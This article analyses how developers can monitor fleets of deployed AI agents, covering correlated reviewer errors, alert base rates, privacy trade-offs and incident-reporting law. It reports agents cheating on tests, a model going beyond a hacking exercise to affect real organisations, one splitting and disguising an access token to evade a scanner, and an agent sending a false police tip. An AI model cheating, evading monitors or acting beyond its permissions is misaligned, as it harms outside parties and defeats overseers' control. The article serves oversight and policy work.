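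Within a company, the habit of cheating depends partly on what an agent remembers. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. A business could reduce the risk by starting new agents for new tasks, but it would lose some of what the old ones had learned about the work.

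### Why copies make poor second opinions

All copies of a model have the same weights, so they share its faults. But they don't all make the same mistake at once, because their tasks differ and the software picks each word partly at random. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

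Testing before release will probably miss a fault that appears in one session in a million, but in a deployed fleet that handles 100 million sessions a day, that fault will occur about 100 times a day.

Some companies ask one copy of a model to check another's work. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If three reviewers made their mistakes independently, all three would miss only 0.1%. If they all missed the same actions, they would still miss 10%, however many similar reviewers the company added. Repeated checks by one model can also miss nearly the same actions each time. Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of its 40 simulated attacks, and the monitor missed half of the attacks all ten times. If each try had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, the chance of missing a given attack all ten times would be less than 1 in 1,000.

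A copy can still be a useful reviewer. In Vaid's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna turned down 171 of 172 cheats as a reviewer, though the same model also cheated readily. Judging whether code breaks a rule is a different task from finding a way to pass a test, and a model can do one well and the other badly. The first reviewer may therefore be worth having, but a second and third copy with the same instructions add much less. A company that wants an independent second opinion could use another developer's model, an ordinary program that checks for forbidden actions, or a person.

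### A hundred real alerts among a hundred thousand

Suppose a developer's fleet handles 100 million sessions a day, and one in a million is harmful. An automated monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it catches 90 of the 100 harmful sessions but also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 points to a harmful session.

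If each alert takes a person ten minutes to check, the company needs almost 2,100 people working eight hours a day. A cheaper option would be to run a second automated check on the flagged sessions and show people only those that both checks flag. If the second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 81 of the 90 real alerts (90%) and about 100 of the 100,000 false ones (0.1%). Four people could review the remaining alerts.

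The result depends almost entirely on independence. Companies that hire experts to test their own defences will often trigger the first monitor, because their requests look like attacks. A second monitor that reads the same text in the same way will flag many of them again. In the third row below, the second check repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms instead of one in 1,000:

| Checks | Real alerts left | False alerts left | People needed |
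|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 100,000 | About 2,100 |
| A second, independent monitor | 81 | 100 | 4 |
| A second monitor that repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 81 | 10,000 | 210 |
| A second monitor that always agrees with the first | 90 | 100,000 | About 2,100 |

A developer can also use two monitors to catch more harmful sessions, by investigating any session that either one flags. Two independent monitors would together catch 99 of the 100 harmful sessions, but would also raise about 200,000 false alarms. Two monitors that always agree would still miss the same ten harmful sessions that one misses alone.

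The invented rate of one in a million is close to some real figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two in a million of the model's responses, and found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000. These figures include only what the monitors noticed. If one session in 10,000 involved getting around a restriction, the fleet in the example would produce 10,000 such sessions a day. Most would probably be trivial, and the developer would have to decide which ones a person should review.

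If cheating spreads as it did in Vaid's first network problem, harmful sessions will also come in clusters. An investigator who confirms one should next check the agents that had read the same files, because this is likely to find far more harmful sessions than checking a random sample of the fleet.

### What a developer can see

A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a harmful plan. In one internal test, a scanner stopped OpenAI's long-running model from using an authentication token, a code that grants access to a system. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when needed. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole session. If the session seems likely to cross a limit, the monitor pauses it and alerts the user, who can let it continue.

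OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. A customer might have disagreed about one of these, a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if the command had not timed out.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter response that the company chose for its own tests. A classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A developer could tolerate occasional false alarms in its own tests, but in the example above, the same response would wrongly end 100,000 customers' tasks a day. Pausing tasks is less disruptive for honest customers, but it does little good if the user who receives the alert is the one misusing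 the model, so the developer needs to hear about serious cases too.

On a hosted service, a developer can also investigate the people behind the sessions. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described attacks on multiple victims by a political hacker using stolen access keys, by people seeking money and by a state spy. But a developer's own coverage can have gaps, judging by the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

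Developers can learn about general patterns without staff reading conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, has Claude summarise each conversation without names or other private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, discards groups that come from too few users and shows analysts a description of each remaining group. This can reveal hundreds of accounts producing the same spam. Clio is poorly suited to finding one agent that sent one false tip, because discarding small groups to protect individuals also removes rare events.

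Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none of their prompts or answers. An automated monitor can still check a session while it runs, but nobody can run a better search on it later. On Amazon's Bedrock, the developer doesn't see the prompts or answers, and Amazon keeps prompts to Claude Fable 5 for no more than 30 days. If Haiku's false tip had been under the same limit, the record would have been gone by 17 August, six weeks before Anthropic found it. Anthropic receives no reports from Claude on closed military networks. Developers also receive no reports from copies of open models that people run themselves.

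### Privacy against oversight

Customers have good reasons to want these gaps. Their prompts may contain a hospital's medical records or a law firm's client secrets. A developer that stored every conversation for years would create a valuable target for thieves, and governments might demand access to the archive. Some customers would probably move to an open model, which they could run without reporting to anyone, leaving the developer with even less to monitor.

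A developer may be able to protect other people while storing less of its users' conversations. Most of what Anthropic reported in October involved contact with outside computers, such as a form sent to the police or a command run on a university's server. For agents, a developer could keep a record of those actions for a year and delete the rest of the conversation much sooner. An investigator could then find out which agent had contacted a victim's server without reading every user's private questions. The record would still need protection, because a form can contain personal information and a list of websites can reveal a lot about a person.

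If a customer won't allow even that, it could keep the record itself and agree to search it when the developer reports a new kind of fault. This would suit a hospital with its own security team but not a customer that uses agents to attack others, so the developer would need a way to check who its customers are before granting the exemption.

### What the law makes developers report

Since 1 January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. Outside tests designed to provoke deception,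 it covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but sets no fixed deadline for them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that does set deadlines. A first report is due in two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

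The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not have counted under either law, because it injured nobody and caused no serious damage. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, a former head of the US government's AI standards centre, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

California's deadline runs from discovery, as would the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, so the police would not have heard any sooner under a broader definition. Anthropic told them nine or ten days after it found the tip, within California's 15-day deadline, and almost all of the delay came before it found the tip. Such a deadline also gives developers some reason not to look too hard for incidents, since they don't have to report what they haven't found. To counter this, lawmakers could require developers to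 monitor agents that act on outside systems and to publish how long they take to detect incidents. They could also require developers to notify the affected organisation directly, which SB 53 does not do.
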